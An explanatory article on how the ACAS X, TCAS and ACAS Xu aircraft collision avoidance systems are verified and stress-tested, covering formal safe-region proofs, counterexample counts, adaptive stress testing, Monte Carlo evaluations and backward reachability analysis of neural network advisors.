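| Relative horizontal speed | 187 | 0 to 2,500 ft/s |
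| Direction of relative motion | 37 | 0 to 180 degrees |
| Horizontal distance | 101 | 0 to 200,000 ft |
| Vertical speed of own aircraft | 25 | about −10,000 to 10,000 ft/min |
| Vertical speed of intruder | 25 | about −10,000 to 10,000 ft/min |
| Relative altitude | 45 | −8,000 to 8,000 ft |
| Previous advisory, and whether the pilot is following it | 33 | not numerical |

The number of combinations is

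187 × 37 × 101 × 25 × 25 × 45 × 33 = 648,591,384,375

ACAS X gets that many entries by combining two smaller tables, one with 698,819 points for the horizontal geometry and one with about 38 million for choosing the advisory, so it does not store them all. Neighbouring entries may be completely different, so the researchers could not use symmetry to skip any.

The safe regions make so many checks feasible because each check needs only the arithmetic in the explicit formula, not a simulation of the possible futures from that point. For the 2016 paper, Jeannin and colleagues ran the comparison in about eight days on ten machines with 48 processor cores each.

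In the 2015 comparison, assuming the pilot responds after 3 seconds, 97.7 per cent of the points either were safe or had no available advisory that satisfied the safety conditions. The other 2.3 per cent, or 15,160,434,734 points, were counterexamples, where the table's advice failed the conditions but another advisory would have satisfied them. Assuming an immediate response, 2.4 per cent of the points were counterexamples.

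The 97.7 per cent is not the share of points that the researchers proved safe. The 2016 paper gives separate counts for a smaller comparison, limited to the roughly 196 billion points at which no advisory was yet in force. With a 3-second delay and accelerations of up to a third of gravity during the delay, there were 14.95 billion counterexamples (about 8 per cent of the smaller total) and 11.59 billion points at which no advisory could help (about 6 per cent).

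The percentages also do not measure risk in flight, because the grid does not reflect how often each situation occurs. Its points are closer together where aircraft are near each other, and it gives a pair of airliners changing height at 10,000 feet per minute the same weight as a pair in level flight.

### One counterexample in numbers

In one of the 2015 counterexamples, two aircraft are 4,000 feet apart and closing head-on at 180 feet per second. The intruder is 1,200 feet higher and descending at 3,000 feet per minute, while the aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at the same rate. They will be closest in 22.2 seconds.

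If neither aircraft changes course, the gap in height changes by 100 feet per second. The climbing aircraft is about 1,022 feet above the intruder at the closest point, and at least 744 feet above it whenever they are within 500 feet horizontally.

ACAS X advises "do not climb". The pilot reduces the climb rate to zero at a quarter of gravity, which takes 6.2 seconds, and the aircraft rises another 155 feet in that time. When the two aircraft are closest, the intruder has descended 1,111 feet and is 89 feet above the first aircraft's starting altitude. The vertical separation is only about 66 feet, so following the advice has caused an NMAC. An advisory to maintain the climb would have kept the original clearance.

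After inspecting the table, the team identified inaccurate estimates of horizontal timing as a major cause, and the developers began improving that part of the system. The 2016 paper describes a similar encounter in which "do not climb" causes an NMAC. The ACAS X team had found that behaviour independently through simulation and was already addressing it in a later revision. Simulation can therefore find this kind of fault too, but the exhaustive comparison also showed the other grid points where the advice failed the same test.

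### Why a counterexample may be harmless in flight

The 2015 analysis evaluates the safety of each advisory as if the pilot would follow it forever. But ACAS X recomputes its advisory every second, and it often begins with a mild one that it can strengthen or reverse later. The researchers tested the full system on encounters built from many of the counterexamples, and it resolved many of these encounters with later advisories.

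Other counterexamples depend on worst-case pilot behavior. In one, the intruder starts 1,000 feet above and is descending, and ACAS X initially gives no advisory. The pilot happens to climb for one second before ACAS X advises a descent. In the resulting NMAC, the aircraft are 99.84 feet apart vertically, about two inches inside the limit. The safety conditions are also sufficient but not always necessary, so an advisory can fail the test without making an NMAC possible.

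The development team told Jeannin and colleagues that the first test was too strict to be useful. In response, the researchers defined a "safeable" advisory as one that is safe or can still be made safe by a later advisory. They proved new regions for this weaker condition and repeated the comparison with 16 combinations of pilot delay and acceleration. The number of counterexamples fell from about 15 billion to between 32 million and 899 million.

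Some of the remaining cases are more worrying. In one, the intruder is 300 feet above the other aircraft and 1,500 feet away, and the horizontal distance is closing at 90 feet per second. The intruder is descending at 3,000 feet per minute and the lower aircraft at 2,000. ACAS X advises the lower aircraft to maintain its descent, but the intruder will be only about 30 feet above it when they pass. The strongest descent that ACAS X can advise later is 2,500 feet per minute, which is too slow to prevent this. Telling the pilot to climb at the start would have avoided the NMAC.

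Fewer counterexamples do not always mean safer aircraft. With almost no stray acceleration, lengthening the two pilot delays in the model from 0 and 1 seconds to 5 and 7 reduced the safeable counterexamples from 266 million to 32 million, but it raised the number of points with no safe option from 11.03 billion to 11.64 billion. The count of counterexamples fell because a slower pilot has fewer safe options, and points with none are not counted as counterexamples.

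### The gap between the model and the aircraft

Several assumptions separate the model from a real flight:

- The intruder keeps a constant velocity, and neither aircraft turns.
- ACAS X knows all positions and speeds exactly. In practice its sensors are noisy.
- There is one intruder, and it has no collision avoidance system of its own. A second system would change the intruder's path and coordinate its advice with the first.
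- The comparison uses the scores in the table alone, without the corrections that ACAS X makes in flight for the ground or for coordination. Including them would have made the calculation several orders of magnitude larger.
- The comparison covers only the grid points.

Jeannin and colleagues defend the straight-line assumption by arguing that most aircraft fly straight most of the time. That makes it a reasonable first test, but an intruder that turns or levels off can make safe advice dangerous, or the reverse.

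The limit to grid points matters because real aircraft are nearly always between them. Suppose that at one point "climb" scores 10, "descend" 0 and "level off" 8, and at the next point "climb" scores 0, "descend" 10 and "level off" 8. Halfway between, interpolation gives 5, 5 and 8. The system therefore advises levelling off, which is not the best choice at either point, so checking only those two points would never test that advice. The 2016 paper therefore describes the comparison as a thorough test of the table, not a verification. The theorem covers a continuous range of positions, so researchers could use the same safe regions to check the spaces between grid points, but the paper leaves this for later work.

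ACAS Xa has developed further since run 13. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, standards bodies finalised its performance standards in September 2018, European airspace opened to it in March 2025, and it is now replacing TCAS on commercial aircraft. The FAA's technical standard for it took effect in February 2020. The safe regions carry over to later versions because they do not depend on the table. The counts of safe points and counterexamples apply only to run 13, so the comparison must be repeated for each new table.

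### An intruder that manoeuvres

*Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) removed part of the straight-line assumption. It treated the encounter as a game in which the pilot of the equipped aircraft tries to avoid an NMAC and the intruder can do anything within stated limits. The proof therefore covers both hostile and confused intruders, provided they stay within those limits.

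In one version, the intruder can change its vertical acceleration at any time, up to a maximum b. ACAS X tracks an intruder's position and velocity but not its acceleration, so the pilot may be unable to react to each change. The winning strategy is to accelerate at a + b instead of a. However the intruder accelerates, the gap between the two aircraft then changes at least as favourably as it would with a straight-flying intruder, so the original safe region still applies.

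This requires an aircraft that can accelerate harder than the intruder. If the intruder can accelerate at g/8, the pilot's aircraft needs 3g/8, which is more than the g/3 expected of pilots for even the most urgent ACAS X advisories.

In another version, the intruder controls how fast the horizontal distance closes, between zero and a fixed maximum, but cannot turn around and chase. An advisory must therefore be safe for every closing speed in that range, which makes the safe region smaller. Cleaveland and colleagues also proved a safeable version for vertical manoeuvres but left horizontal manoeuvres with follow-up advisories to future work.

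The game theorems are weaker in one respect than the earlier theorem, which covers every pilot who complies with the advisory. They show only that the pilot has some way to avoid an NMAC. A pilot who accelerates upwards at the standard quarter of gravity may not be following the winning strategy if the intruder also accelerates upwards. The paper also contains no new comparison with the score table, so it does not show how often ACAS X gives safe advice against a manoeuvring intruder.

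Allowing follow-up advisories lengthened the proofs far more than letting the intruder manoeuvre vertically did. The simplest model took 163 proof steps, which KeYmaera X checked in 18 seconds, and adding vertical manoeuvres by the intruder increased this to 196 steps and 35 seconds. The safeable model, which allows follow-up advisories, took 3,402 steps and about 30 minutes with a straight-flying intruder. With a vertically manoeuvring intruder, it took only 2,782 steps and about 23 minutes, because experience with the earlier proof helped the researchers find a shorter one. Cleaveland and colleagues caution that these numbers partly reflect how they chose to write each proof.

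### Making the proofs easier to change

Much of the original work was manual, and later researchers have automated parts of it. Kheterpal, Tang and Jeannin wrote a program that derives the explicit boundary of a safe region from a planned path (*Automating Geometric Proofs of Collision Avoidance with Active Corners*, 2022). The program finds which corners of a moving shape trace the boundary at each slope of the path, and adds checks at the points where those corners change. They proved the method sound and complete for convex polygons that move in two dimensions without rotating. When applied to earlier aircraft studies, the program automatically reproduced results that had required considerable manual proof.

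An engineer who changes a model after proving it safe may also have to repeat the whole proof. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (Prebet and Platzer, 2026) reduces this work by proving a relation between the old model and the new one. If every state the new model can reach is also reachable in the old one, any safety property of the old model holds for the new one too.

They tested this on the ACAS X step that replaces the "for every t" formula with the explicit one. The two formulas are equivalent only under certain conditions, such as some constants being nonnegative, and the prover's older replacement rule could not use such conditions. Carrying the safety proof over by hand had taken more than 200 proof commands, and the new method needed 16.

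The method alone cannot extend a proof to a model with more possible behaviours. If the intruder can manoeuvre instead of only flying straight, for example, someone still has to prove that the new behaviour is safe.

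## A search for likely failures in the same aircraft system

The proof about run 13 of ACAS Xa covered only the score table, in a simplified encounter. Lee and colleagues, members of the ACAS X validation team, tested that version's complete software in a simulator. Two or three aircraft carried the software, and their pilots could turn, climb and change speed. They used adaptive stress testing (AST), which searches for the most likely simulation run that ends in an NMAC. AST relies on reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm learns by trial and error which choices earn the highest total reward.

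### The simulated encounter

Each simulated aircraft repeats the same cycle once a second. Its sensors measure the distance, bearing and altitude of the other aircraft, ACAS X may issue an advisory, the pilot gives commands, and the simulator computes the aircraft's next position. A run lasts up to 50 steps and stops early if an NMAC occurs.

The simulated pilots obey every advisory, but they take five seconds to respond to the first one and three seconds to respond to later changes. Before their first response, a random model of their intended flight supplies commands for acceleration, vertical rate and turn rate. Once they respond, the advisory determines the vertical rate command and the other two stay random. These commands are the only disturbances because the experiments used sensors without noise. With two pilots and three commands each, a run can have up to 300 disturbance values.

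The random model for two aircraft came from radar data. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) explains how researchers build such an encounter model. They extract close encounters from radar tracks and fit two Bayesian networks, which are graphs that record how the probability of one variable depends on others. One network generates the starting situation, and the other the changes from each step to the next. The models that preceded ACAS X used nine months of tracks covering much of the continental United States.

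Lee and colleagues drew one starting situation for each search and kept it fixed while the search varied what the pilots did next.

### The search as a decision problem

ACAS X's designers computed its score table from a Markov decision process in which the aircraft chooses advisories and chance determines the rest. AST also uses a Markov decision process, but its search algorithm chooses the disturbances, and ACAS X is part of the environment that responds to them.

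The state is everything in the simulator at a given second, including the internal memory of the collision avoidance software. An action is a set of disturbance values for the next step, and the simulator computes the state that follows. The reward has three parts:

- R_E, a fixed bonus, if the run ends in an NMAC
- −d, if the run ends without one, where d is the distance between the aircraft at their closest
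- log p(x | s) at every step before the end, where p(x | s) is the likelihood of disturbance x in state s

The likelihood of a run is the product of the likelihoods of its steps. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, which is what reinforcement learning maximises. Every failing run earns the same bonus, so the failing run with the highest total reward is also the most likely one.

For example, suppose a run has five steps. At each step the pilot holds the present vertical rate with probability 0.9, changes it mildly with probability 0.09, or changes it sharply with probability 0.01. Set R_E to zero, measure d in feet and use natural logarithms. Four possible runs then score as follows:

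| Pilot's choices | Outcome | Probability | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three holds, two mild changes | NMAC | 0.0059 | −5.1 |
| Three holds, two sharp changes | NMAC | 0.000073 | −9.5 |
| Four holds, one mild change | Miss by 150 feet | 0.059 | −152.8 |
| Five holds | Miss by 600 feet | 0.59 | −600.5 |

The NMAC with mild changes scores 2 log 0.09 + 3 log 0.9 = −5.1. It scores higher than the NMAC with sharp changes because it is 81 times as likely. Both NMACs score higher than the two misses, although the misses are far more likely, and the closer miss scores higher than the wider one.

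This order depends on the scale of d. If the tester measured d in nautical miles, a miss by 600 feet would subtract only 0.1, and the run with five holds would score −0.6. The search would then rank an uneventful flight above either NMAC. Lee and colleagues therefore require the gap between the bonus and the miss penalty to be large enough to outweigh differences in likelihood.

Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues, in *Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2015), first used a reward of minus infinity for any run without a near mid-air collision (NMAC). This matched the goal exactly but scored a miss by 150 feet the same as a miss by five miles, so the algorithm sampled largely at random until it happened on a failure. They then replaced the infinite penalty with the miss distance, which let the search favor runs in which the aircraft came closer together.

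### Searching with random seeds

The FAA supplied ACAS X as a compiled program with an internal state that the search could not read, save or set. The search therefore had no direct way to return to an interesting moment and try something else.

Lee and colleagues solved this with random seeds. A seed is the starting number for a random number generator, and the same seed always produces the same sequence. At each step, the search gives the simulator a seed, which the simulator uses to draw the disturbances from the encounter model. To return to the tenth second of an earlier run, the search restarts the simulator and replays the first ten seeds. The simulator has to report only the likelihood of each step, whether an NMAC has occurred, and the miss distance.

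The method that picks the seeds is Monte Carlo tree search, which also underlies strong programs for the board game Go. It builds a tree in which each branch is a seed and each node is the list of seeds that leads there. Every iteration simulates one complete run:

1. Starting at the root, the algorithm either follows a seed it has tried before or adds a new one. It adds one when the node has fewer than kN^α seeds, where N is the number of visits to the node and k and α are settings.
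2. When it follows an existing seed, it picks the one with the highest value of Q + c√(log N / n). Q is the average total reward from that point on in earlier runs through the seed, n is the number of those runs, and c controls how strongly the algorithm favours seeds it has seldom tried.
3. On reaching a node that is not yet in the tree, it adds the node and completes the run with random seeds.
4. It updates the averages along the path and keeps a separate record of the best complete run so far.

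The team set c to 100. Suppose a node has had 100 visits, and one seed averages −850 after 50 tries while another averages −900 after four. The formula gives about −820 for the first seed and −793 for the second, so the algorithm tries the second, less-tried seed again.

A seed's numerical value is unrelated to the behaviour it produces. Seed 41 may produce a gentle left turn and seed 42 a steep dive, so success with one seed gives no information about its neighbours. This limitation comes from treating the software as a black box, which also lets the same algorithm work on any simulator whose seed the tester can control.

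### The failures in run 13

For two aircraft, Lee and colleagues searched from 100 starting situations, with 2,000 iterations each, and found an NMAC in 18 of them. For three aircraft, they placed the aircraft evenly around a circle, all flying towards the centre, and searched from 100 starts with 1,000 iterations each. They found an NMAC in 25 of these.

These percentages do not measure how often ACAS X fails, because the starting situations favoured close encounters and the algorithm made thousands of attempts to turn each one into an NMAC. The team built the three-aircraft situations without traffic data, drawing speeds and altitudes evenly from set ranges.

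In the journal version of the study (2020), Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues compared tree search with plain Monte Carlo simulation, which draws every seed at random. They ran both methods on a laptop from 100 two-aircraft starts, for up to about 2,500 seconds per start. They gave the methods equal computing time instead of equal numbers of runs because tree search does extra work between runs. Tree search found more NMACs as the time increased, while Monte Carlo found none.

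The researchers sorted the failing two-aircraft runs by hand. Several depended on timing. In one, ACAS X advises an aircraft to climb, but the two aircraft cross in altitude during the pilot's five-second delay. The pilot therefore begins the climb from below the other aircraft and flies up towards it. ACAS X reverses the advice, the pilot takes another three seconds to respond, and the NMAC occurs 36 seconds into the encounter.

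Other runs combined a fast turn, at about 1.5 times the standard rate, with a rapid descent. Some involved a pilot who accelerated hard in the wrong direction before obeying the advisory, although ACAS X resolved most such encounters. In others, two aircraft were about to pass safely at different heights when one suddenly accelerated towards the other. Real pilots are even less likely to do this than the encounter model suggests, because ACAS X issues a traffic alert before any advisory and the simulator ignored the effect of those alerts. Earlier advisories could prevent some of these NMACs, but they would also cause more unnecessary alerts.

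The three-aircraft search exposed a weakness in coordination. Equipped aircraft exchange messages in pairs so that one climbs and the other descends. With three aircraft, one may receive a message from one neighbour not to climb and a message from the other not to descend. Normally it stays level, and the others pass above and below it. In the failing runs, all three received conflicting messages and advisories to fly at the same vertical rate. The aircraft followed these advisories, so they gained no vertical separation and met.

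The ACAS X developers already knew of this problem, and the teams for both ACAS X and TCAS were working on it, but the search found it without any hint about coordination. The proof on run 13 could not have found it because it included only one intruder.

Lee and colleagues give a likelihood for each example, such as 5.3 × 10⁻¹⁸ for the encounter with the badly timed climb. This figure is a probability density, not a probability, and its value depends on the units. Changing a speed from feet per second to metres per second multiplies its density by 3.28, and doing this for 50 values multiplies the density of the run by about 6 × 10²⁵. Densities can rank runs with the same number of values, but a run that reaches an NMAC after 36 seconds has fewer values than one that takes 48 seconds, so a change of units can reverse their order.

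### Failures that only one system has

Regulators deciding whether to replace TCAS also needed to know where ACAS X might do worse. *Differential Adaptive Stress Testing of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) extended the search to look for encounters that end in an NMAC with ACAS X but not with TCAS.

The method runs two copies of the simulator side by side, one for each system, with the same seeds. The reward adds R_E if the ACAS X run fails and subtracts its miss distance otherwise. For the TCAS run, it subtracts R_E if the run fails and adds the miss distance otherwise. The reward also includes the log-likelihoods of both runs, as before.

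Suppose R_E is 1,000, distances are in feet, and we ignore likelihood. If both systems fail, the total is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. If the aircraft miss each other by 800 feet with either system, it is −800 + 800 = 0. If ACAS X fails but the aircraft miss each other by 800 feet with TCAS, it is 1,000 + 800 = 1,800. The search therefore isn't rewarded for finding encounters that are equally bad or equally good with both systems.

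The two simulators begin with identical disturbances. Once the systems give different advice, the aircraft are in different states, and the pilots may act differently even with the same random seed. Part of the difference in outcome can therefore come from the pilots' later choices.

The tests used a later version of ACAS Xa, 0.10.3, also known as run 15. Each search ran 3,000 iterations and took three hours on one processor, so the 2,700 starting situations took 8,100 processor-hours. The team kept the ten best runs from each search. They also added a penalty for pilots who accelerated hard against an advisory, because the developers already knew about those failures and wanted to see others.

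Lee and colleagues later repeated the experiment with the roles exchanged. The results were:

| Search | Starting situations | Runs kept | Runs with an NMAC | Starting situations that produced them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS X fails, TCAS as baseline | 2,700 | 27,000 | 28 | 10 |
| TCAS fails, ACAS X as baseline | 2,700 | 27,000 | 39 | 22 |

The researchers emphasise that the search found 39 per cent more failing runs for TCAS. Runs from the same start may be small variations on one failure, so it is better to compare the numbers of starts, 10 for ACAS X and 22 for TCAS. If each of these 32 starts were equally likely to count against either system, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5 per cent of the time. The result is therefore modest evidence in favour of ACAS X, and it measures how easily the search finds failures, not how often they occur in traffic.

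In one failure of ACAS X, two aircraft approach each other vertically, each at more than 70 feet per second. ACAS X advises both to level off, but they cross in altitude before the pilots can comply. It then strengthens the same advice, which brings them back together. In the TCAS version of the encounter, the system gives no advisory and the aircraft pass without an NMAC. In other examples, TCAS succeeds because it alerts earlier. ACAS X's later alerts reduce unnecessary warnings, but these runs show that alerting later can also lead to an NMAC.

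TCAS failed differently. In one run, two aircraft approach almost head-on at the same altitude, and TCAS gives its first advice just as they cross. By the time the pilots respond, the advice brings the aircraft closer together. TCAS reverses it, but the aircraft cross again before the pilots respond, and they have an NMAC as they cross for the third time. ACAS X gives its advice slightly earlier and does not reverse it. Lee and colleagues suggest that better tracking may explain this. Both systems receive an intruder's altitude in steps of 25 feet, so they must estimate how fast the intruder is climbing, and ACAS X uses a more sophisticated filter to do so.

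### The conventional Monte Carlo evaluation

None of these searches estimates the overall risk. For that, MIT Lincoln Laboratory simulated large sets of encounters with each system and counted the NMACs. Lee and colleagues report the results for TCAS and for ACAS Xa 0.10.3, the version in the differential tests:

| Encounter set | Number of encounters | NMAC probability, TCAS | NMAC probability, ACAS X | Reduction |
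|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLCEM | 5,956,128 | 2.179 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.744 × 10⁻⁴ | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75,173,906 | 4.361 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.627 × 10⁻⁴ | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.106 × 10⁻² | 1.873 × 10⁻² | 54% |

LLCEM is the radar-based model that also supplied the two-aircraft starting conditions for the searches. If every encounter in the largest set counts equally, the set's probabilities correspond to about 32,800 NMACs with TCAS and 27,300 with ACAS X. Counts of that size vary randomly by around 1 per cent, so chance cannot explain the 17 per cent reduction.

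The choice of encounters affects the NMAC probability much more than chance does. The same version of ACAS X has an NMAC probability about 100 times as high in the SA01 set as in the LLCEM set. Each figure is the probability of failure in an encounter of a particular kind, not in an hour of flying. Katz and colleagues add that an NMAC is a stand-in for a collision, and that fewer than one in ten NMACs would involve contact.

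This kind of simulation also measures whether pilots could accept the system. In another 293,101 encounters, alerts went to 252,656 aircraft with TCAS and 121,267 with ACAS X. Reversals of advice fell from 1,029 to 556. A search for NMACs does not produce such totals because it deliberately seeks out unusual encounters.

The evaluation's probability of 3.627 × 10⁻⁴ means one NMAC in about 2,760 encounters, which is not hard to find. Monte Carlo found none in the timed comparison because it was confined to 100 starting situations, whereas the evaluation covered millions. The timed comparison measured how well each method finds a failure from a given start, not how quickly it can collect failures of any kind.

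Random simulation may be competitive for collecting failures. The two-aircraft searches on run 13 used 100 × 2,000 = 200,000 simulated runs and returned 18 NMACs. At the LLCEM rate, 200,000 fresh random encounters would produce about 35. This calculation is rough because the rate belongs to a later version of ACAS X, the laboratory's evaluations included sensor noise, and each search returned only its best run even if it had found other failures. Still, it shows that AST's advantage over Monte Carlo depends on the task. The advantage should grow as failures become rarer, because Monte Carlo then needs more encounters. Katz and colleagues point out that it needs billions when the NMAC probability is 10⁻⁹.

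Researchers therefore judge the tasks by different measures. *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) scores a search for any failure by the share of its runs that fail, and a search for the most likely failure by the highest likelihood among the failures it finds. Only an estimate of the failure probability gives regulators a number to compare with a target, and Corso and colleagues describe such estimates as important for certification. For ACAS X, the Monte Carlo evaluation supported the claim that NMACs were less frequent than with TCAS, and the searches gave developers particular failures to examine. Lee and colleagues report that their results contributed to the certification case.

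### When the search finds nothing

In 82 of the 100 two-aircraft searches on run 13, the best run contained no NMAC. Lee and colleagues gave two possible explanations in 2015. Either no sequence of pilot commands leads from that start to an NMAC, or one does but the search used too few samples to find it. The search result alone is not enough to determine which explanation is correct.

The timed comparison shows that the second explanation applies to at least some empty searches. With more computing time, tree search found NMACs from more of the same 100 starts. A tester who stopped early would have missed NMACs that a longer search found, and an even longer search might have found them from some of the remaining starts.

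In *Adaptive Stress Testing of Collision Avoidance Systems for Small UASs* (2022), Lipkis, Lee and colleagues tested ACAS sXu, the version of ACAS X for small drones. They replaced the tree search with deep reinforcement learning, which trains a neural network to choose disturbances, and report that this significantly improved AST's performance. Whether a search finds failures therefore depends on the algorithm and the amount of computation allowed, as well as on the aircraft system.

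If 2,000 independent random runs from one start all passed, a tester could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure probability from that start is below about 0.15 per cent. Although tree search is designed to find failures, 2,000 passing runs from it do not support the same limit, because it selects its seeds using earlier results.

The 18 failures are better supported, because anyone with the simulator and the list of seeds can replay each one and confirm that the NMAC occurs.

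### The claimed bound on other failures

Koren and colleagues treat the likelihood of the most likely failure as a limit on that of every other failing run. Let p* be the likelihood of the true most likely failure and p̂ the likelihood of the best failure that a search has found. The search supplies only p̂, and all that follows is

p̂ ≤ p*

A search thus gives a lower bound on the worst case. This is also an upper bound only if someone can show that p̂ equals p*.

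Nobody showed this for ACAS X, and there are good reasons to doubt it. Monte Carlo tree search approaches the best run as the number of iterations grows without limit, but the two-aircraft searches stopped at 2,000. With the team's settings of k = 0.5 and α = 0.85, the first step could have about 320 different seeds by then, an average of roughly six runs per seed. The later steps of most runs therefore came from random draws. Q is also an average, so the algorithm may neglect a seed that leads to one very likely failure and many ordinary runs.

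Random sampling is a poor way to find the point of highest likelihood in many dimensions. Suppose a run has 300 disturbance values, each drawn independently from a normal distribution. The most likely run sets every value to its mean. A typical random run has a density about 10⁶⁵ times lower, because each departure from the mean reduces the density and these reductions multiply across the 300 values. The most likely failure would depart from the mean only where that helps to cause the NMAC. A failing run from random seeds also contains hundreds of departures that don't contribute to the NMAC, so a more likely version of the same failure almost certainly exists.

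Even the exact value of p* would not put an upper limit on the total risk. In the five-step example, suppose that an NMAC occurs whenever the pilot makes exactly two mild changes and otherwise holds course. There are ten ways to place the two changes, each with probability 0.0059, so the total failure probability is 0.059. With 50 steps and the same rule, each failing run has a probability of only 0.00005, but there are 1,225 of them, so the total is 0.063. The most likely failure is now more than 100 times less likely, yet the total risk is slightly higher. Dividing a flight into more steps can therefore lower p* without making the flight safer.

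Multiplying p* by the number of failing runs would give a valid limit on the total, but a search does not count those runs and may not even sample them broadly. According to *Model-based Validation as Probabilistic Inference* (2023), falsification methods, among which it includes AST, tend to converge on a single type of failure instead of exploring the whole range. Keeping the ten best runs and penalising a known type, as in the differential tests, gives developers more variety but does not show how much probability lies in the remaining failures.

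## Exhaustive analysis against random simulation on a collision avoidance neural network

The proof and the search for ACAS Xa used different models of an encounter, so their results are hard to compare. *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) applied exhaustive analysis and random simulation to the same model. Bak and Tran studied an early prototype of ACAS Xu, which advises unmanned aircraft to turn rather than climb or descend.

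### Forty-five networks in place of a table

ACAS Xu, like ACAS Xa, was designed to look up its advice in a table of scores, but the table is too large for most aircraft computers. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the table for turns still exceeds 2 gigabytes after being shrunk by a factor of about 180, while a recent flight management computer has 512 megabytes of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to approximate the scores, which cut storage by a factor of about 1,000.

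The prototype has 45 networks of 300 ReLU neurons each. Their five inputs are the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its relative heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine possible values) determine which network runs. Each network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", a weak turn left or right at 1.5 degrees per second, and a strong turn left or right at 3 degrees per second.

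### Open-loop and closed-loop properties

Most research on these networks has dealt with open-loop properties, which concern a single run of one network. For example, if the intruder is directly ahead and moving towards the aircraft, the network must advise a turn. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still uses ten such properties to test general-purpose network verifiers.

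The aircraft can collide even if all ten properties hold. Each advisory changes where the aircraft is a second later, which changes the next input, and this cycle repeats for a minute or more. A closed-loop property covers the whole sequence, so proving it requires a model of how the aircraft move. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, call the open-loop properties "only sanity checks".

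In one failure that Bak and Tran found, an aircraft flies at 114 feet per second and an intruder approaches from behind, on the left, at 1,100 feet per second. If neither turned, the intruder would cross about 13,000 feet behind the aircraft and pass on its right, never closer than about 4,250 feet. But the networks advise right turns for 54 seconds, which turn the aircraft 88 degrees into the intruder's path and leave the two 254 feet apart. The first right turn looks reasonable by itself because it points the aircraft away from the side the intruder is on.

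An open-loop property derived from the aircraft's motion can guarantee closed-loop safety. *Verifying Aircraft Collision Avoidance Neural Networks Through Linear Approximations of Safe Regions* (Julian, Kochenderfer et al., 2019) derives one for VerticalCAS, a simplified open-source system that advises climbs and descents. It starts from the "safeable" regions in the ACAS Xa proof. If the networks follow the rule of always giving a safeable advisory when one exists, an intruder that starts in a safeable region never causes an NMAC. A network verifier found 3,957 counterexamples to this rule in 42,032 queries, which took 11 hours. Some may be harmless, because replacing the regions' curved edges with straight lines slightly enlarged the unsafe part.

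### Rounding the state and stepping backwards

Bak and Tran computed the flights themselves, using a modified system that rounds the state to a grid before each network runs. Every state in a grid cell then gets the same advice, so running the network once gives the advice for the whole cell. This works for a network of any size or design.

Several of the model's assumptions favour the system. The intruder flies straight, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the sensors are perfect, and the equipped aircraft follows each advisory exactly and immediately. An encounter starts with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles) apart, just outside the system's range. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when they are within 500 feet horizontally and have no time left before losing vertical separation.

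The analysis starts from all possible NMACs and works backwards. Only the relative geometry matters, so Bak and Tran placed the intruder at a fixed point, flying east. They first used a grid of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading, which divides the NMAC states as follows:

| Quantity | Number of parts |
|---|---|
| Position of the equipped aircraft within 500 feet of the intruder | 4 |
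| Speed of the equipped aircraft, 100 to 1,200 ft/s | 11 |
| Speed of the intruder, 0 to 1,200 ft/s | 12 |
| Heading of the equipped aircraft | 240 |
| Previous advisory | 5 |
| Flight case: same altitude throughout, or changing relative altitude | 2 |

The product is 1,267,200 sets of states. Covering the whole operating range with the same grid would take about 46,000 position squares instead of 4, or nearly 15 billion sets. Working backwards avoids most of these sets because it covers only states that might lead to an NMAC.

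For each starting set, the algorithm does the following:

1. It takes the last advisory, such as a weak right turn, and computes where both aircraft were one second earlier. With constant speeds and a constant turn rate, a matrix multiplication gives this earlier set exactly.
2. It finds every grid cell that overlaps the earlier set and runs the networks on that cell, one for each advisory that could have come before.
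3. It keeps only the cells for which a network advises a weak right turn. From the others, the aircraft would have flown differently.
4. It repeats the process from the cells it kept. If one lies entirely beyond 60,760 feet, the rounded system can reach an NMAC from a valid start. If none remain, it cannot reach this set of NMACs.

When the algorithm finds a path to an NMAC, it takes a starting point from that path and simulates the flight with the original, unrounded networks. If that flight also ends in an NMAC, the failure is genuine. Otherwise, the algorithm makes the grid finer and tries again. Bak and Tran prove that this process eventually either finds a failure of the original networks or proves the rounded system safe, although the latter does not establish that the original system is safe.

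With five variables on the grid, halving every spacing multiplies the number of starting sets by 32.

### Failures and a limited proof

The analysis usually found a failure of the original networks in less than a minute on a server with 128 virtual processors. In one failure, an aircraft flying at 140 feet per second begins turning as soon as an intruder comes into range but is too slow to get out of the way. In the model, sensors are perfect and pilots follow every instruction, so neither sensor noise nor pilot error can explain these failures.

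Another failure takes 159 seconds and involves an intruder flying at only 390 feet per second. Seventeen seconds before the end, the advice switches from weak left to strong right, just as the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft and its direction from the aircraft jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both numbers describe the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite extremes. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause. Christensen and colleagues suspect the same problem in similar networks and suggest using the sine and cosine of the angle, which do not jump.

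Many failures involved a slow equipped aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the equipped aircraft to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe in this range by checking 3.7 million sets in about 32 minutes, using roughly 68 processor-hours. These speeds are about 590 to 710 knots, faster than airliners normally cruise, so the proof covers few practical flights. Between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found another failure of the original networks, in which the aircraft were 498.5 feet apart at the critical moment, 1.5 feet inside the limit.

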